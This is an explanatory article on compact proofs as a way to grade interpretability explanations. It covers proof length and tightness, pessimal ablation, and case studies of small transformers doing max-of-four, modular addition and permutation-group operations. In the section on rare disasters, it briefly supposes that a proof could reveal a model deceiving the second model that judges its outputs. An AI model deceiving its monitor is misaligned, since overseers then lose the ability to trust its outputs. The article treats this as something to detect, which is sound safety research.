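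These proofs are less formal than the word "proof" may suggest. Gross told AXRP that his team writes $C$ in PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks, and $Q$ with pen and paper, though a proof assistant could handle both. The 2024 paper includes the arguments but none of the traces. $Q$ is also about real numbers, while computers round at every step, so a theorem about the network as it runs would have to subtract one error term for rounding in $C$ and another for rounding in the network. Gross and colleagues expect existing methods to supply these terms, but left that work for later.

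### Length and tightness

The length of a proof is the amount of computation needed to check it. The weights of a network take up far more space than any argument a person would write, so Gross and colleagues ignore the length of the written argument, $Q$, and count only the trace. They report the number of floating-point operations (additions, multiplications and the like) and how that number grows with the size of the vocabulary, the input and the network. In some proof systems a single written line can make the checker do a long calculation, so for those systems they count the checker's steps instead of the lines.

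A proof's length therefore depends on the amount of computation rather than on the size of the network. DeepSeek-V3, a language model with between 600 and 700 billion weights, uses only a fraction of them on each input. Gross estimated that a brute-force proof about it would be about as long as one about an ordinary model with 40 billion weights.

Tightness is the ratio $b/\bar s$ of the bound to the true performance $\bar s$, the network's average score over $D$. A proof that certifies 80 percent for a network with 99.8 percent accuracy has a tightness of 0.80. When brute force is infeasible, nobody knows $\bar s$ exactly. Gross and colleagues estimated it by sampling for networks that read five or more numbers, so the tightness they report for those networks has statistical error, although the bound does not.

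The shortest possible proof certifies that accuracy is at least 0 percent. It takes no computation, and its tightness is zero. A brute-force proof has a tightness of 1 but is usually far too long. A prover who knows nothing about the network can write a proof between these extremes by running the network on some of the inputs and counting the rest as wrong. If the prover picks half of the inputs, choosing only ones the network gets right, the proof certifies 50 percent. The bound rises linearly with proof length until it reaches the true accuracy. A proof whose bound falls below this line is not useful, because running the network on some of the inputs would certify a higher accuracy with a proof of the same length.

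Very short proofs can beat the line easily. A proof a million times shorter than brute force beats it by certifying anything above 0.0001 percent. The 95 percent proofs in the 2024 paper are about four million times shorter than brute force, so they lie far above the line, but so would a proof that certified 1 percent. It would be better to compare each proof with the tightest bound possible at its length, but nobody knows what that bound is. Gross thinks much of the region above the line is out of reach for any proof. For example, he sees no way to do better than certifying a single input when there is only enough computation to run the network once.

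He suggested aiming for a proof that goes through the weights once and the inputs once. Such a proof takes roughly as many steps as the number of weights plus the number of inputs, while brute force takes roughly the product of the two. With a billion of each, the proof would take about two billion steps instead of a billion billion.

A proof's length doesn't include the work of finding it, whether researchers spend months studying the network or a computer does a long search. If a search produces a complicated list of numbers that makes the proof work, only reading and verifying the list counts toward the length. Gross and colleagues apply this rule to the singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a table of weights into simple pieces ordered by size. They count the work of checking that the pieces are valid and add up to the table, but not the work of computing them. The same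 rule applies to the straight line, since the prover has to find inputs that the network gets right before writing the proof.

A compact proof can therefore take more work to produce than a brute-force proof. It saves computation overall only if people check it many times, reuse $Q$ on many networks, or use it to cover more inputs than they could run the network on.

### Cases, stand-ins and worst cases

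To get above the line, a prover has to cover many inputs with one calculation. The usual recipe is to divide the inputs into groups, find a cheaper stand-in for the network's behaviour in each group, and bound the worst result that the stand-in allows. If group $i$ has probability $p_i$ under $D$ and the proof shows that the score in it is never below $b_i$, the bound for the whole distribution is

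$$b = \sum_i p_i\, b_i$$

A made-up example small enough to work by hand shows each step. A network reads three digits $x$, $y$ and $z$, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, and should answer "yes" if $x$ is at least 5. It computes

$$s = x - 4.5 + g(y) + h(z)$$

and answers "yes" if $s$ is positive. Training has left some clutter in the tables $g$ and $h$. Their entries are all zero except that $g(8) = -0.4$, $g(9) = 0.4$, $h(8) = -0.3$ and $h(9) = 0.3$. The network gets two of the 1,000 inputs wrong, namely 5, 8, 8 and 4, 9, 9, so its accuracy is 99.8 percent.

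The proof groups the inputs by $x$, which gives ten groups of probability 0.1 each. Whatever $y$ and $z$ are, $g$ and $h$ together can't move $s$ by more than 0.7. For $x$ of 6 or more, $s$ is at least $1.5 - 0.7 = 0.8$, so the network is right on every input in those groups. The same holds for $x$ of 3 or less. For $x$ of 4 or 5, $g$ and $h$ could change the answer, so the proof counts both groups as entirely wrong and certifies an accuracy of at least 80 percent. $C$ finds the largest and smallest entries of the two tables and makes ten comparisons. $Q$ is the observation that, for each $x$, no input can do worse than one with the worst entry from each table.

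More cases give a better bound. Splitting the groups for 4 and 5 by the value of $y$ makes 28 groups. Only two fail, $x=5$ with $y=8$ and $x=4$ with $y=9$. Each has a probability of 0.01, so the bound rises to 98 percent. By comparison, running the network on 28 inputs would have certified a bound of only 2.8 percent.

In Gross and colleagues' general version, the stand-in can take relaxed inputs, which need not match any input the network could receive. In the example, a relaxed input combines a digit $x$ with any entry from $g$ and any entry from $h$. $Q$ must prove that the network's score on each real input is at least the stand-in's score on some matching relaxed input, and that the stand-in does worst at one of a few boundary inputs. $C$ then only has to fill in the weights and evaluate the boundary inputs. People have searched for the minimum in advance, as part of $Q$, whereas most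 optimization programs search while they run.

Gross told AXRP that he starts with the proof length he wants. For example, if the length may grow with the cube of the vocabulary size, the proof can treat every combination of three tokens as a separate case. He then works out how much of each network part's behaviour he can capture within that limit. In the digit example, knowing that the answer depends mostly on $x$ and barely on $y$ and $z$ saves work.

 

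### Pessimal ablation

The usual way to test an explanation is ablation, which means overwriting the parts the explanation leaves out. Suppose someone explains the digit network as "it compares $x$ with 4.5." This explanation leaves out $g$ and $h$, and the result of the test depends on what replaces them.

| Ablation | What replaces $g$ and $h$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 100% |
| Mean | their averages, which are also 0 here | 100% |
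| Resampling | their values on another, randomly chosen input | 99.8% on average |
| Pessimal | the values that do most harm for the given $x$ | 80% |

Zero and mean ablation give a better score than the original network's because they remove the clutter and so measure a different network. Resampling keeps the clutter at its usual size. It gives the right figure here because $y$ and $z$ are independent of $x$, but in general the figure can be too high or too low. Only pessimal ablation always gives a lower bound on the original network's accuracy, which is why Gross and colleagues describe their proofs as a form of it.

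The drawback is that the proof allows for combinations that rarely occur. The worst entries of $g$ and $h$ coincide on one input in a hundred, yet the ten-group proof fails to certify any of the hundred inputs with $x = 5$. Gross compared the task to explaining how a person grows. A full explanation would have to describe the growth processes and also show that nothing in the body acts like any of the poisons that could stop them. He said interpretability researchers spend little time on the second part.

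### A measure of explanations

If a good explanation makes a proof shorter or tighter, the proof can be used to grade the explanation. *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes the obvious alternative. Researchers state a hypothesis about which internal values matter for a behaviour. The hypothesis implies that certain values could be replaced with values from a different input without changing the behaviour, so the researchers make those replacements and measure how much of the performance remains. Redwood Research tried this on a small language model that continues repeated patterns and on a network that checks whether parentheses balance.

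Gross's main criticism is that causal scrubbing gives a perfect score to the whole network as an explanation of itself. If every part counts as important, there is nothing to swap, so performance stays the same. Preferring explanations with fewer parts doesn't fix this, because someone can declare the whole network to be a single part. Filan suggested measuring an explanation's length in bits. Gross replied that "it computes the maximum" would then be a nearly perfect explanation of a network that always finds the largest number, although it describes what the network does and not how.

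An explanation that includes the whole network and one that leaves out almost everything both lead to long proofs. Using the whole network as the explanation gives the brute-force proof, which is as long as a proof ever needs to be. The explanation "it computes the maximum" is short, but a prover who knows nothing else still has to run the network on every input to confirm it. Proof length here means the length of the computation that connects the explanation to the weights, because a very short program with a loop can still take a very long time to run.

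Gross also praised causal scrubbing. He expects that a probabilistic version of compact proofs would look much like it, but would also count the computation needed to test the explanation and work out its predictions. Filan said researchers had learned from causal scrubbing that some of their explanations held up less well than they had thought, and Gross replied that compact proofs are even more pessimistic.

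Gross and colleagues also measure unexplained dimensionality, the number of values a proof has to look up because the explanation doesn't account for them. A brute-force proof about the digit network looks up 1,000 answers, while the ten-group proof looks up the 20 entries of $g$ and $h$. In their experiments, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer unexplained dimensions. This is weaker evidence of a link between brevity and understanding than it may seem, because looking up values makes up a large part of a proof's length.

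An explanation should be judged by both the length of its proof and the tightness of the bound. Across all the proofs in the 2024 paper, those that used more understanding had looser bounds, because they were also much shorter and discarded more information. Comparing two explanations by tightness alone would therefore often favour the one that explains less. Among proofs of the same type, however, more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds.

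Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, rate compact proofs and three other approaches by how well they take into account properties that philosophers of science have proposed as marks of a good explanation, such as accuracy, simplicity and being hard to adjust after the fact. The other approaches are clustering a network's inputs, sparse autoencoders (auxiliary networks that break internal activity into simpler components) and circuits (subsets of the network that carry out a task). Compact proofs do well, mainly because they reward accuracy and simplicity directly, and because a non-vacuous bound generally requires an account of the actual mechanism. They do poorly on unification, the ability to explain many phenomena with the same few ideas.

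The ratings are Ayonrinde and Jaburi's own judgments, and Jaburi has co-written work on compact proofs with Gross. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also point out that compact proofs evaluate explanations but don't produce them, and that nobody knows how to get informative bounds for much larger models.

That last problem limits how well the method can grade explanations. Gross said that, judged strictly by compact proofs, current interpretability work is "horrible." He expects that a proof about a large language model could merge inputs the network treats almost identically, such as two capitalizations of a word, but that relying on most explanations more complicated than this would make the bound useless. If nearly every explanation scores close to zero, the scores can't be used to tell which is better. So far the method has given informative grades only for small networks.

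### Rare disasters and the choice of property

Gross's remedy for rare disasters is to give the dangerous cases more weight, which changes the $p_i$ in the formula for $b$ but not the $b_i$. In the digit example, if all the weight moves to inputs with $x = 5$, the ten-group bound falls from 80 percent to 0 and the 28-group bound falls from 98 to 90, while the network's true accuracy on those inputs is 99 percent. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that a bound may be poor for a distribution far from the one they designed the proof for, since the proof then uses too little computation on the inputs that matter. Improving the bound takes more cases in the dangerous region, which makes the proof longer. It also requires someone to know where the danger lies, and the disasters that worry people most may be ones nobody has thought of.

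Another of Gross's proposals is to enlarge the distribution until it includes whatever might happen. Someone who fears that a chatbot will explain how to build a bomb could take all sequences up to a certain length as equally likely inputs, and ask a second model whether each output is harmful. This removes the need to predict what users will type, but it weakens what an average can establish. Suppose the inputs that people actually send make up a share $q$ of the enlarged distribution. All the failures might fall among them, so the proof only shows that

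$$\text{failure rate on real inputs} \;\le\; \frac{1-b}{q}$$

With $b = 0.999999$ and $q$ equal to one in a billion, the right-hand side is 1,000, so the proof is consistent with the model failing every time. Sensible text makes up far less than a billionth of all possible token sequences. Enlarging the distribution therefore helps only if the proof certifies every case, or at least every case that contains real inputs.

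The proposal also makes the proof harder. The scoring function $f$ includes the second model's output, so $C$ has to bound the behaviour of two networks instead of one.

Filan raised the more basic difficulty on AXRP that nobody knows what property of a large model to prove. Gross considers this the lesser problem. He thinks a sufficiently short proof of even a weak property, such as that another model judges the outputs safe, would reveal which parts of the network produce the safe-looking behaviour. He hopes the same parts matter for real safety. A reader of the proof might find that the outputs look good because they are good, or that the model is deceiving its judge.

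Under this reply, the theorem itself would guarantee only the weak property, and confidence in anything stronger would come from a person's reading of the proof. The reply also depends on a very short proof existing. Filan said that if such a proof would reveal so much, he was now more pessimistic about getting one, and Gross agreed that this was warranted.

Gross gives an example from ordinary software of a weak property with strong consequences. Suppose someone proves that a web browser never prints a document unless the user clicks the print button. An attacker who could run arbitrary code in the browser could make it print, so the proof also rules out every attack of that kind. Gross noted that a proof showing only that unwanted printing is very rare would not rule out these attacks. A bound on average performance below 100 percent is a claim of this weaker kind.

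## Networks with nonlinear layers: modular addition and group operations

The four-number transformer has attention but no ReLU. Outside attention, it only multiplies by tables of weights, so a prover can multiply the tables together once and use the result for every input. Nearly all language models also contain layers of ReLU-like units, called neurons, and this shortcut doesn't work for those layers. In late 2024 Gross co-wrote two papers on small networks with one such layer.

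Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, illustrate the difficulty by counting weights. Without ReLUs, $k$ successive $m \times m$ matrices collapse into one with $m^2$ entries. With ReLUs between the matrices, all $km^2$ entries matter, and the complexity grows exponentially with the number of layers.

Even one nonlinear layer makes a compact proof harder to find. Suppose a network reads two whole numbers, $a$ and $b$, each from 0 to 58. Without a ReLU, a neuron's effect on the output is a part that depends on $a$ plus a part that depends on $b$, so two lists of 59 values describe it for all 3,481 pairs. With a ReLU, the neuron outputs $\mathrm{relu}(u(a) + v(b))$. If $u(a) = 5$, lowering $v(b)$ from 0 to $-3$ lowers the output by 3, but if $u(a) = 1$, it lowers the output by only 1. Because the effect of $b$ depends on $a$, a prover with no further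 insight has to compute every pair, as in a brute-force proof. Gross told AXRP that interpretability researchers can already apply this lesson by paying the most attention to nonlinear layers, which seem to be the hardest parts of a network to compress.

### Adding numbers on a circle

Modular addition works like addition on a 12-hour clock, where five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. Yip and colleagues trained transformers to add two numbers modulo 59, as if on a clock with 59 hours. Each network had 512 neurons, was trained on 80 percent of the 3,481 possible pairs, and ended up adding every pair correctly. The researchers fixed the attention, so each network averaged its representations of the two numbers before the ReLU layer.

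Earlier work had explained what happens before and after the neurons. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues found that such networks place each number on a circle, and Zhong and colleagues described how networks with fixed attention use the circle, a method they called the "pizza" algorithm. To add 9 and 5 on a 12-hour clock, the algorithm averages the points on the rim at 270 and 150 degrees. The average is their midpoint, which lies in the direction of 210 degrees, half the sum of the two angles. Doubling that angle gives 420 degrees, which is the same as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock.

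In general, the network places the number $a$ at the angle $ka$, where $k$ is a whole-number multiple of $2\pi/59$. The midpoint of two numbers is

$$\tfrac12\big(\cos ka + \cos kb,\; \sin ka + \sin kb\big) = \cos\tfrac{k(a-b)}{2}\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{k(a+b)}{2},\; \sin\tfrac{k(a+b)}{2}\Big)$$

The network that Yip and colleagues examined most closely used four circles at once, with the multiples 12, 18, 21 and 22. Nobody had explained how the neurons double the angle. Zhong and colleagues had confirmed the doubling by running the network on every pair, which amounts to a brute-force proof.

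### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

Yip and colleagues found that nearly every neuron works mainly on one circle. It has an input phase $\phi_i$, an angle that determines which midpoints activate it, and an output phase that determines which answers it supports. The output phase is almost exactly twice the input phase. Apart from the factor $|\cos(k(a-b)/2)|$, which is the same for every neuron on the circle, these neurons together give the answer $c$ a logit of about

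$$\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{relu}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k(a+b)}{2} + \phi_i\right)\right]\cos(kc + 2\phi_i)$$

This sum has the form of a standard way to estimate the area under a curve. Each neuron contributes a rectangle of width $w_i$, and the rest of its term is the rectangle's height. As the number of neurons grows, the sum approaches an integral with a simple value:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{relu}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k(a+b)}{2} + \phi\right)\right]\cos(kc + 2\phi)\,d\phi \;=\; \tfrac23 \cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big)$$

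The right-hand side is largest when $c$ equals $a + b$ on the clock, so the correct answer gets the largest logit.

Six neurons with equal weights and phases of 0, 60, 120, 180, 240 and 300 degrees are enough to show this on the 12-hour clock. The midpoint of 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 210 degrees, halfway between the center and the rim, so a neuron with phase $\phi$ receives $0.5\cos(210° + \phi)$. This is positive only for phases 120 and 180 degrees, where the neurons each output 0.43. Their contributions to the answer $c$ are $0.43\cos(30°c + 240°)$ and $0.43\cos(30°c + 360°)$, which add up to $0.43\cos(30°c - 60°)$. The logit is therefore highest for 2 o'clock, at 0.43, followed by 1 and 3 o'clock at about 0.38.

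With six rectangles, the estimated area is 36 percent too large for 9 + 5 and 21 percent too small for 12 + 12. These errors matter little because the answer depends only on which logit is largest. The six neurons get every pair right except opposite hours, such as 3 and 9. The midpoint of two opposite hours is the center of the clock, which has no direction, so every neuron outputs zero.

On a 59-hour clock no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. Using several circles helps, since two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle usually aren't on another. Yip and colleagues found that about 84 percent of the neurons also respond weakly to a circle with twice their main frequency, which supports the right answer when the midpoint is close to the center. This weak response also explains why the logits fit a formula without the factor $|\cos(k(a-b)/2)|$ better than the formula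 with it, even though the pizza algorithm predicts the factor.

### What the integration proof establishes

To turn this into a proof, Yip and colleagues had to bound the difference between the rectangles and the integral without checking every combination of $a$, $b$ and $c$. They split the ReLU into two parts, $\mathrm{relu}(x) = x/2 + |x|/2$. The first part is linear, so a prover can handle it with separate lists for $a$ and $b$. For the second part, the rectangles approximate the area under a curve whose slope never exceeds 2, whatever $a$, $b$ and $c$ are, so a rectangle of width $w$ centered on its phase misses the area under its piece of the curve by at most $w^2/2$. The sum of these bounds over all neurons, with a correction for off-center rectangles, bounds the error for every input and answer at once.

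Computing the bound takes one pass over the neurons, while running the layer on every pair takes hundreds of millions of multiplications. For this part of a network, the proof achieves the length Gross suggested as a target, about one pass through the weights plus one through the inputs.

The bound is loose. The table gives the error relative to the average size of the integral, so an estimate of zero would have an error of 1, and any bound below 1 gives some information.

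| Circle | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proved limit on relative error | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Actual relative error | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The proved limits are 11 to 16 times the actual errors, because the proof assumes that every rectangle has the maximum error and that all the errors have the same sign. In the trained network, overestimates in some places largely cancel underestimates in others. The uneven spacing of the phases also raises the limits. Circle 12 has about 116 neurons, and if their rectangles were equally wide and centered on their phases, the same formula would give a limit of 0.20 instead of 0.70. Gross said on AXRP that his team knows which points the network uses but not why those points approximate the integral so well. He added that whenever he got stuck while shortening a proof, he found something about the network that he had only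 thought he understood.

Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks to check that their main one was typical. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency on its input and output sides. Together, these 100 networks used 358 circles, and the actual errors were all below 0.1 on 82 percent of the circles. The median proved limit on those circles was a little under half of the trivial limit.

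These limits cover the error in only one step of the computation, so none of them is a global performance bound. They leave out the linear half of the ReLU, the connection that carries information around the neurons, and several smaller terms. A proof about accuracy would need a bound on the complete logits, which Yip and colleagues left to later work. Their result also depends on treating the two halves of the ReLU separately. When they bounded the whole ReLU at once, the limit for circle 12 was worse than the trivial one.

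### Groups, and an ideal network that combines them

Wu, Jaburi, Drori and Gross did bound accuracy, on a more general task. The hours on a clock form a group under addition. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into an element of the set. In a group, $(x \star y) \star z$ always equals $x \star (y \star z)$, one element changes nothing, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. The six ways to reorder three cups in a row also form a group, but there, unlike in addition, the order of operations matters. If $x$ swaps the cups in the first two places and $y$ swaps those in the last two, then starting from ABC, doing $y$ and then $x$ gives CAB, while doing $x$ and then $y$ gives BCA.

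Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, worked mainly with $S_5$, the group of all 120 ways to reorder five items. They trained 100 networks to take two reorderings and output the combination $x \star y$ (first $y$, then $x$), showing them 40 percent of the 14,400 pairs. Each network has 128 neurons in one layer and gives the answer $z$ the logit

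$$f(z \mid x, y) = \beta(z) + \sum_{i=1}^{128} u_i(z)\,\mathrm{relu}\big[l_i(x) + r_i(y)\big]$$

where $\beta$, $u_i$, $l_i$ and $r_i$ are lists of trained numbers.

Researchers had already published two explanations of such networks. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that the network represents each element as a matrix and uses its ReLUs to multiply the matrices. The circles in modular addition are a special case of this. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander and colleagues, 2024) argued that each neuron treats blocks of elements alike, for example the 24 reorderings that move an item from one given place to another. Wu and colleagues found that both papers had described individual neurons correctly but had not explained how the neurons together produce the answer.

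In the simplest case, the neurons work as a system of penalties. Assign a fixed number $\alpha$ to each place in the row. For every two places $i$ and $j$ there is a neuron that outputs

$$\mathrm{relu}\big[\alpha(x^{-1}(i)) - \alpha(y(j))\big]$$

and lowers the logit of every answer that moves an item from place $j$ to place $i$. Here $y(j)$ is the place to which $y$ moves the item from $j$, and $x^{-1}(i)$ is the place from which $x$ moves an item to $i$. If the correct answer moves an item from $j$ to $i$, then both expressions name the place where the item is after $y$ and before $x$. The difference is therefore zero, and the correct answer never gets a penalty. Every wrong answer gets one, provided that no two places have the same number.

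For the three cups, suppose $\alpha = 0, 1, 3$ for the first, second and third place. For the two swaps above, the correct answer, CAB, has a total penalty of 0, and the other five reorderings have penalties of 1, 2, 3, 3 and 3, so the margin is 1. Any other choice of $x$ and $y$ gives the same six totals, attached to different answers, so this calculation establishes the margin for all 36 pairs.

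A system of this kind needs 25 neurons for $S_5$. The trained networks usually combine several systems, some of which use larger sets of points that the group shuffles as it shuffles the five places. The sizes of these sets explain why, as *A Toy Model of Universality* reported, networks learn one representation of $S_5$ much more often than another with matrices of the same size. The common one needs 25 neurons, and the rare one needs at least 100.

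### From the ideal network to the trained one

A trained network only approximates these penalties, so the proof compares it with an ideal network that follows them exactly. The verifier of Wu and colleagues starts from a list of labels that assigns each neuron its role, and builds the ideal network from it. Running the ideal network once gives its margin $M$, which is the same for all pairs. The verifier then computes, for each pair, a limit $L(x, y)$ on how much of that lead the trained network could lose, based on how far its weights are from the ideal ones. It certifies the pairs for which

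$$M > L(x, y)$$

and their share is the bound on accuracy. In the example with the cups, $M$ is 1. If the trained network's logit for the correct answer is 0.3 below the ideal and its logits for wrong answers are at most 0.4 above, then $L = 0.7$ and the correct answer still wins. If the two figures are 0.6 and 0.5, then $L = 1.1$ and the pair doesn't count, even if the network in fact gets it right.

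A program finds the labels. Its least reliable step is sorting the neurons into clusters, so Wu and colleagues ran it several times for each network and kept the labels that gave the best bound. This is legitimate because wrong labels can only lower the bound.

For a group with $|G|$ elements and a network with $m$ neurons, brute force takes on the order of $m|G|^3$ steps and the verifier on the order of $m|G|^2$. With 120 elements, brute force took 2.20 seconds and the verifier 0.75 seconds, a speedup of about three times. The growth rates alone would suggest a speedup of about a hundred times, but fixed overheads probably matter more at this size. Because brute force is already fast here, the experiment is more useful as a test of the explanation than as a way to save time.

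### What the old and new explanations certified

All 100 networks are almost perfectly accurate, but the verifier certified an accuracy of at least 95 percent for only 45 of them. The average bound was 50.4 percent, with about half of the bounds close to 100 percent and most of the others at 0. Wu and colleagues inspected the networks and found that 45 of the 100 deviated from the explanation in one of two ways. In some, the equivalent of the numbers $\alpha$ varied from neuron to neuron, and in others the neurons for some pairs of places were missing. Networks with the first defect also had larger weights and a higher loss (the quantity that training is meant to reduce), which suggests that training had got stuck on a poorer solution.

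The bound averaged 91.7 percent across the 55 networks without either defect. It was still below 95 percent for at least ten of them, so either the explanation is also incomplete for those networks or the limit on the gap is too loose.

Wu and colleagues also turned the explanation based on blocks into a verifier, and it certified 0 percent for every network. In one network for which the new explanation gave a bound of 100 percent, the explanation based on blocks gave the ideal network a positive margin, but the limit on the gap exceeded that margin. The explanation based on blocks specifies which elements a neuron treats alike but leaves open many of the values the neuron assigns to them, so the proof has to assume the worst case for those values. It also doesn't include $\beta$, so Wu and colleagues trained networks without $\beta$ for this test, but the bounds were still vacuous. The explanation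 based on matrices treats the ReLU step as a black box, so it provides no way to shorten the hardest part of the proof.

A bound of 0 percent is weak evidence against an explanation, because the bound also depends on how someone chose to turn the informal explanation into a proof. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions about the blocks may have been harsher than necessary. A tight bound is much stronger evidence for an explanation, since a mistaken explanation can't produce one.

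Stander and colleagues had used tests that are weaker at detecting a false explanation. They altered a network, for instance by exchanging the lists $l_i$ and $r_i$ or by replacing each ReLU with an absolute value, and checked whether performance changed as their explanation predicted. Wu and colleagues repeated the tests on networks that add modulo 53. The explanation cannot hold for these networks, because 53 is prime and the group has no smaller groups inside it from which to form blocks. Every alteration still changed performance in the same direction as in $S_5$. Exchanging the lists cut accuracy from 99.55 to 3.85 percent, and the absolute value raised it slightly. The results that seemed to support the explanation would therefore have been much the same if it were false.

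The new explanation covers fewer of the networks trained on some other groups. Of 100 networks trained on $S_4$ (the 24 reorderings of four items), 48 had one of the two defects, as did 78 of 100 trained on $A_5$, a group of 60 elements. Wu and colleagues also tried to bound the loss, which depends on how confident the network is as well as whether it is right, but neither of the two methods they tried gave a meaningful bound.

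### The shared symmetry, and whether language has one

Both proofs avoid checking inputs one by one because a change of input only redistributes work among the neurons. On the 12-hour clock with six neurons, 9 + 5 activates the neurons with phases 120 and 180. For 9 + 9, the midpoint moves 60 degrees further around, and the neurons with phases 60 and 120 do the same job for the answer 6. In the integral, the substitution $\theta = \phi + k(a+b)/2$ does this for all inputs:

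$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{relu}[\cos\theta]\,\cos\big(kc - k(a+b) + 2\theta\big)\,d\theta \;=\; \cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big)\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{relu}[\cos\theta]\cos 2\theta\,d\theta$$

The last integral contains no $a$, $b$ or $c$. Its value is 2/3, but Gross pointed out on AXRP that the argument requires only that it be positive. The penalties for $S_5$ allow a similar relabeling, since different reorderings only change which neuron compares which two places. Gross said that the symmetry in the modular addition paper inspired the work on groups.

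The symmetry is exact in the ideal $S_5$ network, which has one neuron, or an equivalent set of neurons, for every pair of places. It is only approximate in modular addition, where a limited number of unevenly spaced neurons are used in place of a continuous circle, so the integration proof has to account for an error that the ideal $S_5$ network doesn't have. Going from ideal to trained weights adds a separate error, and Gross said the calculations for it were the same as in the work on four numbers.

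Filan objected that group operations are the study of symmetry, so finding symmetry in these networks is little evidence about language. Gross replied that he uses the word more broadly, to mean that a network treats inputs alike when they differ only in ways that don't matter. He expects this in language too, such as with synonyms, because a network can get new inputs right only if it treats them like inputs it was trained on. In March 2025, he called this a hope. His project on language models was then four weeks old and had not yet covered how their nonlinear layers handle such inputs.

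Merging synonyms alone would not shorten a proof by much. If a language had 50,000 words in 25,000 pairs of perfect synonyms, merging the pairs would reduce the number of possible ten-word texts about a thousandfold, from roughly $10^{47}$ to $10^{44}$, and each additional word would still multiply the number by 25,000. Ignoring irrelevant words could reduce the number far more. If only the words in two fixed positions affected the answer, 2.5 billion cases would remain. In real text, however, the positions that matter change from sentence to sentence, and a proof has to show that the words in the other positions have almost no effect.

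Synonyms are also rarely perfect. "Big" and "large" are interchangeable in most sentences, but not in "big sister" or in a question about how many letters a word has. A prover working on language would have to find such exceptions and bound their effect, whereas the definition of a group already determines which changes make no difference.

The $S_5$ networks are some evidence against relying on generalization alone. The task is perfectly symmetric, and the networks learned it almost without error from 40 percent of the pairs, yet 45 of the 100 networks lacked the exact symmetry that the proof uses. Wu and colleagues suspect that the networks with missing neurons approximate the full set of penalties the way the modular addition networks approximate an integral. If so, a proof about them would also need to bound the approximation error.

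## How small unexplained errors grow into useless bounds

Every compact proof so far has had to handle approximation errors like those in the modular addition and group networks. An explanation accounts for most of a table of weights and leaves a remainder that looks random and barely affects the network's answers. The proof has to show that this remainder can't change the answers on the inputs it certifies. Gross and colleagues call such a remainder structureless noise and see it as a key obstacle to short proofs. When Filan asked on AXRP how much of a proof deals with error terms and how much with the core explanation, Gross said that essentially all of it deals with error terms. Working out what the idealized network does takes very little computation, while showing that the trained network stays close to it takes about as much as several runs of the network.

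### Worst-case and typical errors

Suppose that 1,024 errors, each either +0.01 or −0.01, add up inside a network. If they all have the same sign, the total is 10.24 in size. If their signs are independent and equally likely to be plus or minus, most of them cancel. The average of the squared total is then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\textstyle\sum_i e_i\big)^2\Big] = \sum_i \mathbb{E}[e_i^2] + \sum_{i\neq j}\mathbb{E}[e_i e_j] = 1024 \times 0.01^2 + 0 = 0.1024$$

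and the square root of this, 0.32, is the typical size of the total. A total beyond 1 in either direction comes up less than once in 500 tries.

The worst-case total error grows in proportion to the number of errors, but the typical total grows only with the square root of that number. The worst case is 32 times the typical one for 1,024 errors and 1,000 times for a million. If the right answer wins by a margin of 2, these errors wouldn't be a concern in practice, but a proof that uses only their sizes can't rule out a wrong answer. A checker could add up the actual errors for any one input, but they change from input to input, so it would have to go through the inputs one at a time again.

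The gap between the worst-case error and the typical error widens when errors pass through several weight matrices. In a product of four matrices with an inner width of 32, each entry is a sum of 32 × 32 × 32 = 32,768 terms, so the worst case is about 181 times the typical one. For eight such matrices, the factor is about 185,000.

### The attention scores of the four-number network

The transformer that finds the largest of four numbers computes its attention scores by multiplying four tables together. The result is a 64 × 64 table with one row for each number that might come last in the sequence, where the network produces its answer, and one column for each number it might attend to. This table is nearly rank one, meaning that all its rows are nearly multiples of a single list. In the network that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, the singular value decomposition gives a first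 piece of size 7,440 and a second of size 15. The first piece expresses the explanation in numbers, since it makes the score rise with the number attended to and hardly depend on the row. Each step up, such as from 61 to 62, adds about 7 to the score (before the usual rescaling).

Multiplying the four tables takes more computation than reading them, so the researchers looked for a proof that avoids it. They split the largest pieces off from each table, two from each outer table and one from each inner table. The product then expands into 36 terms, and 35 of them are simple enough to compute exactly. The last term is the product of the four random-looking remainders, and the proof needs an upper bound on the largest difference between two entries in the same row of that product.

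| How the checker limits the remainder | Limit | In steps between numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply all four tables and look | 1.85 (exact) | 0.3 |
| Multiply them into two groups, then bound the product of the two | 7.94 | 1.2 |
| Multiply the largest singular values of the four tables | 43 | 6 |
| Bound the row differences one table at a time | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply the Frobenius norms of the four tables | 2,732 | about 400 |

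The limits of 7.94 and 97 both come from an inequality that Gross and colleagues call the max row-diff trick. For a row $a$ and a table $B$,

$$\max_{i,j}\big((aB)_i - (aB)_j\big) \;\le\; \sum_k |a_k| \,\max_{i,j}\big(B_{k,i} - B_{k,j}\big)$$

Taking absolute values discards the signs, so positive and negative terms can no longer cancel. Using the inequality once loosens the bound by a factor of about four here, and using it repeatedly, one table at a time, loosens it by a factor of about 52. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, is even quicker to compute. It is a good estimate of the largest singular value when one piece dominates a table, but it overestimates that value for a random-looking table, which has many pieces of similar size. Even so, it was the best limit the researchers knew that a checker can always verify with less work than a full decomposition.

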